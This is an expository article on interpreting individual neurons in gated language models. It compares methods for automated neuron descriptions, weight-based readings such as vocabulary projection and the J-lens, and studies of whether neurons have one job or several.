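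Choi and colleagues compared their descriptions with ones written by a person and ones generated with other prompts. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) compared neurons with the entries of sparse autoencoders, which the paper calls features. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, so all the neurons they studied were gated.

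Two yes-or-no tests can replace simulation and need much less compute. In detection, a language model reads the description and picks out the passages that contain an activation. In fuzzing, some tokens in every passage are marked, and the model decides whether they are the ones with activations. Guessing gets about half the answers right in either test. Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings of descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

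Paulo and colleagues also changed which activations counted. They divided a unit's activations into ten equal groups, from weakest to strongest, and drew ten test passages from each. Another 100 passages contained no activation. The same model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, wrote the descriptions and took the tests. These are the median scores:

| What the description is of | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
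| SAE features, Gemma 2 9B (131,000 features) | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Neurons, Gemma 2 9B (top 32 per token) | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Neurons, Gemma 2 9B (top 256 per token) | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| SAE features, Llama 3.1 8B (262,000 features on MLP outputs) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Neurons, Llama 3.1 8B (top 32 per token) | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Neurons, Llama 3.1 8B (top 256 per token) | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| A randomly chosen description | 0.51 | 0.51 |

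Features did much better than neurons in both models. Llama's neurons did barely better than a random description, and about as well as the features of an SAE with random weights, which scored 0.55 and 0.54. Yet Choi and colleagues found descriptions that predicted the strongest activations fairly well in the chat version of the same model. Both results can be right because they concern different questions, but the second depends on choices that suit SAEs better than gated neurons.

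The first problem is deciding when a neuron is active. An SAE feature is exactly zero on almost every token, so it can be counted as active whenever it isn't zero. A gated neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, so Paulo and colleagues had to impose a cut-off, and counted only the "top k most activated neurons" at each token. The top 32 are about 0.2% of the neurons in a Llama layer. Whether a neuron counts as active therefore depends on the other neurons' activations as well as its own. A neuron could respond identically to "Colorado" in two sentences but count as active in only one of them, and a description of that neuron alone could not predict the difference.

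A second problem is that a gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative. If "most activated" means the largest values, the test ignores the negative pole and covers at best half of what the neuron does. If it means the largest magnitudes, passages from both poles are mixed together and a single description has to fit them all, which would be hard even if each pole had a clear meaning.

The quality of a description also depends on which passages the explainer is given. Paulo and colleagues show this with two SAE features. One fires on "buffer", but also on "buff" and the name "Buffy". A description based only on the strongest passages mentions buffers and scores 74% in detection, while one based on passages from the whole range includes the other words and scores 93%. The result is the opposite for a feature about food and leftovers. The description based on the strongest passages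 scores 89%, but the one based on the whole range is a vague statement about prepositions and articles and scores 54%. If a neuron's weak activations are mostly noise, using examples from the whole range could hide a clear pattern among the strongest ones.

None of this explains the whole gap. The SAE features were also tested over their full range, and they passed. A stricter cut-off of 32 neurons per token instead of 256 raised the detection score by only 0.02 in Gemma and not at all in Llama. The experiment is good evidence that SAE features are easier than neurons to describe across their whole range, but weaker evidence about what a neuron does at one pole when it fires strongly.

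### Goodfire's tests on a larger model

Tigges and colleagues, at Goodfire, concentrated on the strong activations. In November 2026 they published a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a gated model with a mixture-of-experts design. Each of its MLP layers consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. About 3 billion of the model's 35 billion parameters are in use at any one token. A neuron does nothing unless the router picks its expert, so the router does some of the selecting that a neuron in Llama has to do by itself. This may make the neurons easier to describe than Llama's, and it is a reason for caution in applying the results to ordinary models. (GLUScope doesn't directly support mixture-of-experts models, so nobody can simply look up the same neurons there.)

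Tigges and colleagues make three claims about neurons: most weak activations matter little to the model, most neurons have one main function, and short descriptions are enough to predict what neurons do. For the third claim, they used descriptions written by agents, which are language models that can run experiments on a neuron instead of only reading a list of passages. They then gave the descriptions to other models and tested them in several ways.

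In the detection test, a judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That looks much better than the 53% for Llama's neurons in the experiment by Paulo and colleagues.

A description that is too broad can still score well against random text, though. Suppose that a neuron fires only on mentions of Colorado, and that the description says "places in the American West". The judge correctly accepts every passage about Colorado. If one random passage in a hundred mentions another place in the West, the judge gets only that one wrong, so the description scores 99.5%, the average of 100% and 99%. If the random passages were replaced with passages about Utah and Wyoming, the judge would accept all of those too, and the score would drop to 50%.

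Accuracy on an even mix of firing and non-firing passages can also overstate how useful a description would be for searching ordinary text. If a neuron fires in one passage out of a thousand and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds, then among 100,000 passages the judge finds 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires. It also wrongly flags 4,995 others, so the neuron fires in fewer than 2% of the flagged passages.

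Paulo and colleagues also used random text, so the easy comparison doesn't explain why their scores were so much lower. The cut-off for a strong activation doesn't obviously explain it either. Goodfire puts most of a neuron's influence above the 97th percentile of its activations or below the 3rd, which is about 6% of them, and the top 32 neurons per token are a much smaller share. The remaining possible explanations are the different model, the better explainers, the treatment of the two signs and the weaker activations that Paulo and colleagues included in their tests. As for the explainers, *Automating interpretability with agents* describes an agent that could test its own hypotheses about SAE features. It only matched the scores of EleutherAI's standard pipeline, and human experts scored worse than both. Letting an agent run experiments therefore doesn't guarantee a higher score, at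 least on features that were already fairly easy to describe.

Goodfire's second test is harder to pass with a vague description. Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions. They then had a model simulate the neuron's activations token by token from the description and put the simulated values in place of the missing ones. If $L_{\text{abl}}$ is the loss with the neuron removed, $L_{\text{sim}}$ the loss with simulated activations and $L_{\text{ceil}}$ the lowest loss that this kind of repair could reach, the share of the damage recovered is

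$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{sim}}}{L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{ceil}}}$$

The simulations recovered 73% of the loss increase that the repair could undo. In a hypothetical case where removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and the repair could undo at most 0.008 of that, a 73% recovery would undo about 0.006.

A correlation weights each token by how far its activation is from the average, whether or not the model depends on that activation. The recovery score gives weight to the tokens where getting the neuron wrong hurts the model's predictions. It also requires the description to predict which token fires the neuron and how strongly, whereas detection requires only a yes or no for the whole passage. But the test covers strong activations, and the 73% is a share of the damage that could be repaired, which may be less than the total damage. The result therefore supports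 the claim that descriptions capture the main part of what a neuron does when it fires strongly, but leaves open what it does the rest of the time.

For the third test, a model used the description to write new text. Some of this text fired the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. But when EleutherAI had a model write ten examples for each of 300 SAE features in GPT-2, a significant fraction of the descriptions produced no text that fired the feature. A description that is too broad should often fail, since most sentences about the American West don't mention Colorado. It can still pass if the model writes many passages and only the best one counts. A description that covers one of a neuron's triggers and misses another will pass easily, because the model never has to write text for the missing one.

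### Whether a description holds on other text

A description can only cover what was in the corpus. Shone and Dunlap cite a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues, that explanations of neurons change with the dataset, as one of the observations that led researchers away from neurons. The problem is worst when a description is based on a short list of strong examples. The Pythia neuron whose strongest activations were nearly all on German words beginning "Schönhe" would get a different description from a corpus without any German. GLUScope's corpus is almost entirely English and computer code, so for a neuron that responds mainly to Japanese, GLUScope would show only the other text that activates it.

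The LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised this objection against Goodfire's study four days after it came out. People want to interpret models partly in order to foresee bad behavior in situations that nobody has tried, and ordinary text says little about those. The post asks which texts Goodfire used and proposes five kinds to test:

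- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- gibberish
- "glitch" tokens, which make models behave strangely
- system prompts and similar documents that developers emphasize in training
- jailbreaks, meaning prompts designed to get around a model's safety training

The post also suggests a simple baseline test of whether an explanation predicts the model's behavior any better than reading the prompt does. It contains no experiments, so it shows a gap in the evidence rather than an error in Goodfire's results.

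Testing on held-out passages doesn't close this gap if they come from the same corpus as the passages the explainer read, and neither does getting a similar average score on two corpora. Paulo and colleagues found that SAE features were about as easy to describe from one large collection of web text as from another, with median detection scores of 0.74 and 0.76. But they scored each description on text from the corpus it came from, so a feature could have had two different descriptions, both with good scores. The corpus also affected which features fired. With short passages, 15% of the features in one SAE never fired on 10 million tokens from the first collection, compared with 1% on the second.

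Goodfire's synthesised text is a better answer, because it tests the description on passages that were in no corpus. If a description captured only a coincidence in the data, text written from it should not push the neuron's activation above its previous maximum. The test rules out descriptions of things that don't really fire the neuron, but not the possibility that jailbreaks or gibberish also fire it for an entirely different reason, because nobody would write such text from the description.

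Checking for that second kind of mistake requires using the descriptions on a different sort of text. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons to detect harmful text without training on any labelled examples. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons using their strongest passages, their automated descriptions and what they add to the residual stream. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search by keyword or similarity, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. The descriptions therefore carry over to some extent to the kind of text that safety researchers care about. It is harder to say how much the descriptions contributed to this result, since the selection also used the neurons' outputs.

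## Reading a neuron from its weights

A description built from passages depends on which passages the researcher had, but a neuron's weights are the same whatever text the model processes. Weights are also quick to compare. Gerstner and Schütze needed less than a minute per model to compare the weight vectors of every neuron, but about 25 hours to record the most extreme activations in OLMo-7B alone. However, a weight vector is hard to interpret because it is a list of several thousand unlabeled numbers.

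### Turning a vector into tokens

The usual way to label a weight vector is vocabulary projection, which multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. For the output vector this follows from the architecture. If we ignore the final normalisation and everything later layers do, an activation of *a* changes the token scores by

$$\Delta\,\text{scores} = a\,(W_U\, w_{\text{down}})$$

Suppose the residual stream had two dimensions and the vocabulary had three tokens: "here", with unembedding vector (1, 0), "there", with (0, 1), and "the", with (−1, −1). A neuron with output vector (−1, 2) has dot products of −1, 2 and −1 with these vectors, in that order. An activation of 3 raises the score of "there" by 6 and lowers the other two by 3 each, and an activation of −3 does the reverse.

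The same multiplication, applied to the gate and up vectors, lists the tokens whose unembedding vectors they resemble. In late layers the residual stream mostly holds a guess about the next token, so these lists roughly show which guesses make the gate or up value large. For one neuron in layer 29 of OLMo-7B, the top tokens are "here" and "therein" for the gate vector, "here" and "in" for the up vector, and "there" for the output vector. From the weights alone, one would expect the neuron to promote "there" when the model is leaning towards "here" or a similar token. Its strongest activation in 20 million tokens is on the words "here or", just before "there".

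A neuron's weights don't always show what it fires on. One neuron in the last layer has "score" among the top tokens for its gate and output vectors, but it fires on "Paris". Gerstner and Schütze say they don't know why.

Sorting the vocabulary always produces a list of top tokens, even for a random vector, so researchers check whether the top tokens stand out from the rest. Avrahamy and colleagues observe that neurons with one coherent concept have high kurtosis in this projection, and use kurtosis to split a neuron's weights into several simpler channels. A neuron with low kurtosis may have no clear meaning, or its meaning may not show up in a list of tokens.

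This happens in early layers, for example, where the stream mostly represents the current token, and not necessarily in the coordinates that the unembedding matrix uses. Gerstner and Schütze sometimes got clearer lists from the input embeddings, the vectors the model starts from for each token. One neuron in layer 4 fires on "Egypt". Its output seems to promote "ian", as in "Egyptian", when read with the unembedding matrix, but with the input embeddings, "Egypt" appears in the lists for all three of its vectors.

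Vocabulary projection also misses any effect that passes through later parts of the network. The entropy neuron in GPT-2 acts through the final LayerNorm and has hardly any direct effect on individual tokens. Neurons that switch attention heads on or off need not have a direct effect either. A neuron in a middle layer may mainly provide input to later neurons, in which case its top tokens could be meaningless even if its function is simple.

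Reading a gated neuron also requires the sign of its activation, which the weights alone don't determine. Gerstner and Schütze guess the usual sign from the angle between the gate and up vectors. If the two vectors point the same way, the gate and up values should usually have the same sign, which makes the activation positive. They call this guess "not very trustworthy", and it fails for the "again" neuron.

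### Following the effect through later layers

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method that takes later layers into account. They call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change, in which each entry gives how much one output number changes when one input number rises slightly. They build the lens for layer $\ell$ as follows:

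1. Run the model on a prompt and choose a token position *t*.
2. Compute how a tiny change to each number in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ would change each number in the final layer's stream, at position *t* and at every later position.
3. Average these tables over all positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text.

The result is one matrix per layer:

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; t,\; s \ge t}{\text{average}}\;\; \frac{\partial h_{L,s}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

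where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position *t*, *L* is the final layer, and *s* is position *t* or any later one. To read a neuron's output vector, one computes $W_U J_\ell w_{\text{down}}$ instead of $W_U w_{\text{down}}$. Ordinary vocabulary projection is the special case where $J_\ell$ changes nothing, as if the later layers simply passed the vector along. The J-lens lists the tokens that the vector makes more likely on average, either immediately or further on in the text.

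Researchers call many such tools "lenses" and most often use them to read the whole residual stream. In *the logit lens zoo*, the LessWrong user mischief (2026) loosely defines a lens as anything that turns activations into "somewhat human-interpretable, maybe causally relevant output". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect. As the model counted, the J-lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the reply.

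Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to read the output vectors of single neurons. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers. This is in slight tension with one argument for the J-lens, that representations change from layer to layer. If neurons write in nearly the same coordinates at every layer, plain vocabulary projection should work for many of them.

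The averaging in the J-lens can hide real effects, and gated layers make this more likely. Suppose an early neuron works by changing the gate value *g* of a later one, whose up value is *u*. The later neuron's activation is Swish(*g*) × *u*, so the rate at which it changes with *g* is

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial g} = \text{Swish}'(g)\, u$$

When the gate is open, this rate has the same sign as *u*. If the later neuron's up value is positive about as often as it is negative, the early neuron's effects can cancel when averaged over contexts, even if they are large in each one. In a ReLU model the corresponding rate is never negative, and in a GELU model it is never more than slightly negative, so this kind of cancellation hardly arises.

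The J-lens also only covers concepts that correspond to a single token. Its output is noisy and mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers, so it helps little with the early-layer problem. A variant called the R-lens uses a different rule to trace effects backward through the network. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of lenses for open models, reports that the R-lens's measured advantage over the J-lens is cleaner readings in early layers.

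Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, attribute some of the noise to token positions whose erratic gradients corrupt the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, fits a Jacobian to each group and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad groups. It also includes the R-lens's rule. The result is still one matrix per layer, so researchers can apply it to a neuron's output vector in the same way. Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe the work as preliminary, and they tested how well the lens finds intermediate steps in a model's reasoning but not how well it labels neurons.

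Most people don't have to fit a lens themselves. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, hosts J-lenses for open models including Qwen. Neuron Lens, a 2026 database, covers Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B.

### Comparing the three vectors with one another

Gerstner and Schütze's main analysis compares a neuron's three weight vectors by their cosines, without using any tokens. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. If the output vector lies close to a direction that the neuron reads, the neuron strengthens or weakens something already present in the residual stream.

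They treat a cosine as clearly different from zero if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5. They call this cut-off relatively permissive, which is true compared with a perfect match, but it is strict compared with chance. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers, the width of OLMo-7B's stream, typically have a cosine of only about ±0.016.

Some of the signs carry no information. As explained earlier, reversing both the up vector and the output vector leaves a neuron's behavior unchanged. This flips the sign of the gate–up cosine and of the gate–output cosine, so neither sign means anything by itself. The up–output cosine keeps its sign because both of its vectors flip. Gerstner and Schütze therefore define six classes from the up–output cosine, with its sign, and the size of the gate–output cosine, without it. (What they call "depletion" appears here as "weakening".)

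| Class | Up–output cosine | Size of gate–output cosine | Effect when the gate is open | Neurons in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Strengthens a direction that both vectors read | 260 |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Strengthens what the up vector reads | 122,347 |
| Weakening | Below −0.5 | Above 0.5 | Pushes against a direction that both vectors read | 847 |
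| Conditional weakening | Below −0.5 | Below 0.5 | Pushes against what the up vector reads | 12,483 |
| Proportional change | Near 0 | Above 0.5 | Adds or subtracts what the gate vector reads, in proportion to the up value | 23,942 |
| Orthogonal output | Near 0 | Below 0.5 | Writes something that neither vector reads | 192,377 |

In the conditional classes, the gate works as a switch. Suppose a neuron's up and output vectors both point towards the prediction "review", and its gate vector detects that a verb is likely to come next. When the gate is open, the neuron makes "review" more likely if it is already somewhat likely, and pushes the stream further away from "review" if the stream already points away from it. The positive and negative poles therefore both amplify what is already there, so a neuron of this kind may not need two unrelated descriptions.

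If the roles are swapped, with the gate and output vectors pointing towards "review" and the up vector detecting that a verb is likely, the neuron belongs to the proportional-change class. When "review" is present, the neuron strengthens it if a verb is likely and weakens it otherwise.

The 12 models look surprisingly similar. In all of them, the median up–output cosine is positive in the early layers and negative at the end, where weakening becomes more common. In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of neurons write to a direction they read (every class except orthogonal output). This share is as high as 50% in layers 7–11, and conditional enrichment accounts for more than 80% of these neurons across the model. In OLMo-7B, the overall share is 45%.

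The first layer varies most. In Yi-6B, 68% of first-layer neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. This class almost disappears in the layers that follow, then makes up about 25% of the neurons in each of layers 11–17.

These percentages depend a good deal on the cut-off. One neuron that promotes "these" has a gate–output cosine of −0.4992 and counts as conditional weakening, but a cosine 0.0008 lower would have put it in the plain weakening class. Many neurons labelled orthogonal output belong to clusters clearly to one side of zero, so they partly strengthen or weaken what they read.

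At the other extreme, hardly any neurons have cosines close to 1 or −1. Gerstner and Schütze take this to mean that the neurons add something new but related. A neuron might detect "Ireland" and write "Dublin", for example.

A class label shows how a neuron's output relates to its input, but not what either of them means. A conditional enrichment neuron could strengthen one clear concept or a mixture of ten. Still, for the large group of neurons that strengthen what they read, a good description of the input should also partly describe the output, and a researcher can identify these neurons from the weights.

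### Two readings of one concept

In all 12 models, the gate and up vectors of most neurons are nearly orthogonal. This suggests that a typical neuron multiplies two unrelated quantities, which would make it harder to read. Gerstner and Schütze propose a more encouraging explanation, which they call double checking: the two vectors may test for one concept in different ways.

Take a stream with two dimensions, a gate vector (1, 0), an up vector (0, 1) and a concept that points along (1, 1). The gate and up vectors are at right angles, but the concept has a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each of them. The table compares this neuron's activations with those of a neuron whose gate and up vectors are both (1, 0):

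| Input | Gate and up both (1, 0) | Gate (1, 0), up (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the concept | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| (1, −1) | 0.73 | −0.73 |
| (−1, 1) | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| (−1, −1) | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The neuron with identical vectors responds as strongly to (1, −1), which is at right angles to the concept, as to the concept itself. The double-checking neuron has a strong positive activation only if both coordinates are positive, so its positive activations cover a quarter of the plane instead of half, apart from the weak outputs when the gate is closed.

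A ReLU neuron with a single input vector along (1, 1) gives zero for (1, −1), but it too fires on half the plane. For the input (3, −1), its activation is 2, while the double-checking neuron's is −2.9, so the double-checking neuron strongly subtracts its output vector. Multiplying two readings makes the positive pole more selective, but it also creates a negative pole for inputs where the readings have opposite signs.

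A product of two readings can therefore be easier to interpret than a single reading if the two rarely disagree when the gate is open. One neuron that promotes "well" is an example. Its gate and up vectors both respond when the model is leaning towards predicting "well". Its activation reaches 18.6 on the "Oh" of "Oh, well" and never falls below −3.7. Most of Gerstner and Schütze's main examples are similarly lopsided, and the larger pole is often also clearer.

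It is unclear how common double checking is. If a neuron double checks, its gate and up vectors should be at right angles, but the same would be true of vectors for two unrelated conditions, or of two random vectors. In the purest form, a neuron would test for (1, 1) and also write (1, 1). Its output vector would have a cosine of 0.71 with both the gate and up vectors, which would be at right angles to each other. Only 236 neurons in OLMo-7B have roughly this arrangement, so if double checking is common, it must usually take looser forms. A better test would be to label the gate and up vectors of randomly chosen neurons separately and count how often the labels agree.

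### "Review" and "again"

Neuron 4737 in layer 28 (28.4737 for short), which promotes "review", is the easiest to read of the OLMo-7B case studies. Its gate, up and output vectors point in similar directions, with cosines of 0.53 between gate and up, 0.50 between gate and output, and 0.71 between up and output. When "review" is already in the residual stream, the gate and up values are both positive, so the neuron adds more of it. The strongest activation, 13.75, is on the line break after the description of an e-book, where the next word is "Reviews". The most negative activation is only −2.25.

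This is an enrichment neuron whose gate and up vectors also resemble each other. Only 24 of OLMo-7B's 352,256 neurons are of this type.

The "again" neuron, 31.9634, is much harder. With the signs used earlier, its output vector promotes "again", while its gate and up vectors both point away from "again". The up–output cosine is −0.85, so it is a weakening neuron and should push against whatever it finds along that direction. The weights suggest a reason for what it does in each of the three sign combinations described earlier:

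- **Both values positive.** The stream points away from "again", and the neuron adds "again" to correct this. The strongest cases have nothing to do with the word, and Gerstner and Schütze suspect that they are accidents: in a model with more concepts than dimensions, the stream will sometimes point away from "again" for unrelated reasons.
- **Gate positive, up negative.** The stream contains evidence both for and against "again", and the neuron subtracts it. This may stop the model from predicting "again" where a similar word such as "meanwhile" belongs.
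- **Both values negative.** The stream already leans slightly towards "again", so the gate value is only a little below zero, and the neuron weakly adds more "again".

In the last case the neuron strengthens the prediction that, judging by its weights, it should weaken. If the model used ReLU on the gate instead of Swish, the neuron's output in this case would be zero. Gerstner and Schütze believe this was the first demonstration that negative Swish values can play a crucial role in a transformer. "Crucial" seems too strong for activations of at most 1.58 in one neuron, particularly as they did not remove those activations to see what would change.

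There is broader evidence that negative gate values matter. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning et al., 2025) found that models use negative inputs to GELU and Swish in a small subset of neurons for grammar. The paper reports that ablating these neurons did less damage to performance on benchmarks unrelated to grammar than a control ablation with the same effect on perplexity. An analyst who treats Swish as a smooth ReLU would miss these effects, whether working from the weights or from the strongest activations.

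Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that their case studies could be criticized as cherry-picked. They considered only the neurons whose output vectors strongly affect a few tokens, which are about 1,700 neurons, or 0.5% of those in the model. From these, they chose the neuron with the highest kurtosis for five of the six classes, and the clearest suppression neuron for the orthogonal output class. All six neurons are in the last few layers, where vocabulary projection works best, and they warn that their interpretations may not apply to earlier layers or to polysemantic neurons.

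## Deciding whether a neuron does one job or several

The "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (neuron 2760 in layer 28) has at least two jobs if we count by the contexts that make it fire, one for the fourth Gospel and one for password-cracking software, but only one job if we count by what it writes. We could also count by its role in the network, meaning which neurons make it fire and which ones use its output. That count could be one or two, because the neurons that respond to the Gospel are presumably different from those that respond to the software, but later layers may use the resulting "John" the same way in both cases.

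This neuron's gate opens only for negative activations, so a positive activation requires a closed gate and a negative up value. Positive activations are usually weak and make "John" slightly less likely. Someone who counts both poles and includes weak activations might find another job in the positive activations, or only noise. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines polysemantic neurons by their "large, positive activations" on several unrelated concepts. Anyone who applied that definition literally to this neuron would miss the "John" job.

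### One main job, with offshoots

Cammarata's essay gives the best-known estimate. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a gated model without a mixture of experts, about 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and the auditors did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. The essay reports similar results for mixture-of-experts models and for models with up to trillions of parameters. According to the essay, OpenAI's 2023 project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by the project's most generous measure.

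The 90% is a share of poles, so a neuron with a different job at each pole can count twice toward it. The Llama neuron with the Pacific Northwest at one pole and East Coast beers at the other might be an example. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each pole, and many of those would have two jobs in all.

Cammarata acknowledges how much the figure depends on thresholds. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, but its weaker activations include stories about other voyages, as well as steam engines and other technologies of the period. A "Trump" neuron responds more weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump. A strict rater who included the weak activations could count three jobs for the *Titanic* neuron, where Cammarata sees one job with related, weaker responses.

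Two common ways to separate strong activations from weak ones are to keep a fixed percentage of a neuron's activations, or to keep everything above a fixed fraction of its maximum. They can give very different answers. Suppose a neuron fires only on mentions of the *Titanic*, which make up one token in 10,000. The top 3% of its activations would cover 300 tokens in every 10,000, nearly all of them noise, and the neuron would seem to respond to nothing in particular. A cut-off at half the maximum would keep only the mentions. Cammarata prefers to use each neuron's own range rather than a standard cut-off. This makes sense for understanding one neuron, but it makes a percentage across many neurons harder for others to reproduce.

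The measuring tool also affected the count. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it covered only the preceding text. According to the essay, nearly all the "unrelated jobs" that the auditors examined closely had explanations of this kind. That may well be right, but a rater who can search the text both before and after an activation also has more chances to find a connection by accident.

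In the sets that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations. According to the essay, these samples were relatively small. The 97% also measures something different from the 90%, because a neuron with three related jobs isn't an arbitrary mixture.

### How things come to share a neuron

The essay is mainly about why different things share a neuron, and less about the exact count. If the cause is superposition, a model puts unrelated things together only because they don't interfere, and knowing one of them tells us almost nothing about the others. Cammarata instead proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern and grows offshoots during training, which then grow offshoots of their own. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't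 contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would say the neuron had two unrelated jobs.

Part of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in which researchers first described many of these problems. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, the neurons covered broader concepts, so that one car neuron responded to many kinds of car. If gated language models behave the same way, having fewer neurons per layer should make each neuron broader without making it respond to unrelated concepts, but experiments on an image network can't establish that they do.

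A chain like "iy" to "do it yourself" is convincing if someone watched each link appear during training, but much less so if a rater reconstructed it afterwards, because a motivated person can connect almost any two things. A useful control would be to mix strong passages from two different neurons and see how often raters who don't know about the mixing still find one theme. If they often did, a high share of "related" jobs would be weak evidence that the jobs are really related. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the LessWrong user inneratom-ai (2026) announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim, but had not published any results from it by November 28.

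Linsefors gives theoretical reasons to doubt that neurons are in superposition. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. The residual stream also needs compression much more than the hidden vector does. Goodfire's VPD method, which splits a network's weights into subcomponents, yielded fewer active MLP subcomponents than there are neurons, so subcomponents may not need to share neurons.

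Even if this is correct, a neuron may still have more than one job. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two concepts along (1, 1) and (1, −1). The concepts are at right angles and nothing is in superposition, but both neurons respond to both concepts. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Ruling it out requires evidence that the concepts line up with the neuron axes.

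### Sorting firings by circuit

To count the jobs of a neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drove a given firing and how later neurons used the output. This gives a small subcircuit around the neuron. They then identify what each subcircuit computes and cluster the subcircuits into what they call modes. Two passages on different topics can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in both.

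Tigges and colleagues report that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for the vast majority of their causal effect. The rest have a few modes that the method can tell apart. They say some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, so they don't claim that every neuron has only one meaning.

Counting modes still requires choosing what makes two subcircuits similar. The "John" neuron would probably have two modes if the clustering gave most weight to the neurons that drive it, and one if most weight went to how later layers use its output. I suspect no clustering rule can avoid this choice, because the neuron has varied inputs and a uniform output.

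The method can also miss rare modes. If a mode accounts for one in a thousand of a neuron's strong firings, a researcher who examines 200 strong firings has about an 18% chance of seeing it, and would need to examine about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Tigges and colleagues describe one such case, a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode. Nobody who knew only about the Colorado mode would have predicted the tornado mode. Once both are known, it is easy to connect them, since both words end in "ado" and eastern Colorado gets many tornadoes. Either connection would make the tornado mode look like one of Cammarata's offshoots.

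Leaving out weak activations also needs a justification. Tigges and colleagues point out that removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% increase in 23 open models and found that the ordinary ones had to keep a much larger share of their neurons. Even the largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of them on each token. In such a model, an audit of only the top few percent would miss activations that the model evidently uses.

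inneratom-ai also tested how far the router's sorting makes expert neurons look cleaner, by measuring how few distinct tokens accounted for a neuron's strongest activations. In two mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. Sorting the tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on which token it is. The objection also doesn't apply to Qwen3-32B, which has no router.

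Groups of neurons sometimes have a clearer job than their members. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly influence predictions together. They ran the model on 10 million prompts, picked the five most influential neurons in each layer for each prompt, and connected neurons that appeared together much more often than expected from their individual frequencies. They then used a clustering algorithm to divide this network into communities.

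One community helps the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". On 20,339 new prompts, removing the whole community disrupted the prediction, while keeping the community and removing nearly all the other neurons in the same layers preserved it. The last word was "an" in 99.7% of these prompts. Another, similarly specific community promotes "each" in "each other" but not in other contexts.

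We can't use these communities to count each neuron's jobs, because at any one setting the clustering algorithm puts a neuron in exactly one community, even if it works with several. Shilov and colleagues recognise that a neuron may take part in several mechanisms and suggest allowing communities to overlap in future work. Their communities also cover only a small part of what the model does. They account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts. Some of the rest may involve small groups that the method failed to find.

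### Judging by the output

Shone and Dunlap use the J-lens to examine what a neuron contributes to the model's output, and check their readings partly by switching neurons off. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

This is a percentage of cases, whereas Cammarata's is a percentage of poles, so the two could differ a great deal. A neuron that promotes "John" at its negative pole and "butter" at its positive pole never contributes both at once, so it would add nothing to the 1%, even though most people would say it had two jobs. A ReLU neuron can't switch between outputs like this, so a low rate of simultaneous concepts is weaker evidence of a single job for a gated neuron than for a ReLU neuron.

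Under the "at once" condition, firing on varied inputs also doesn't count against a neuron. The "John" neuron contributes one concept in both of its known contexts, so here it is evidence that neurons are readable. A study that looked only at the contexts where the neuron fires might treat it as evidence against that.

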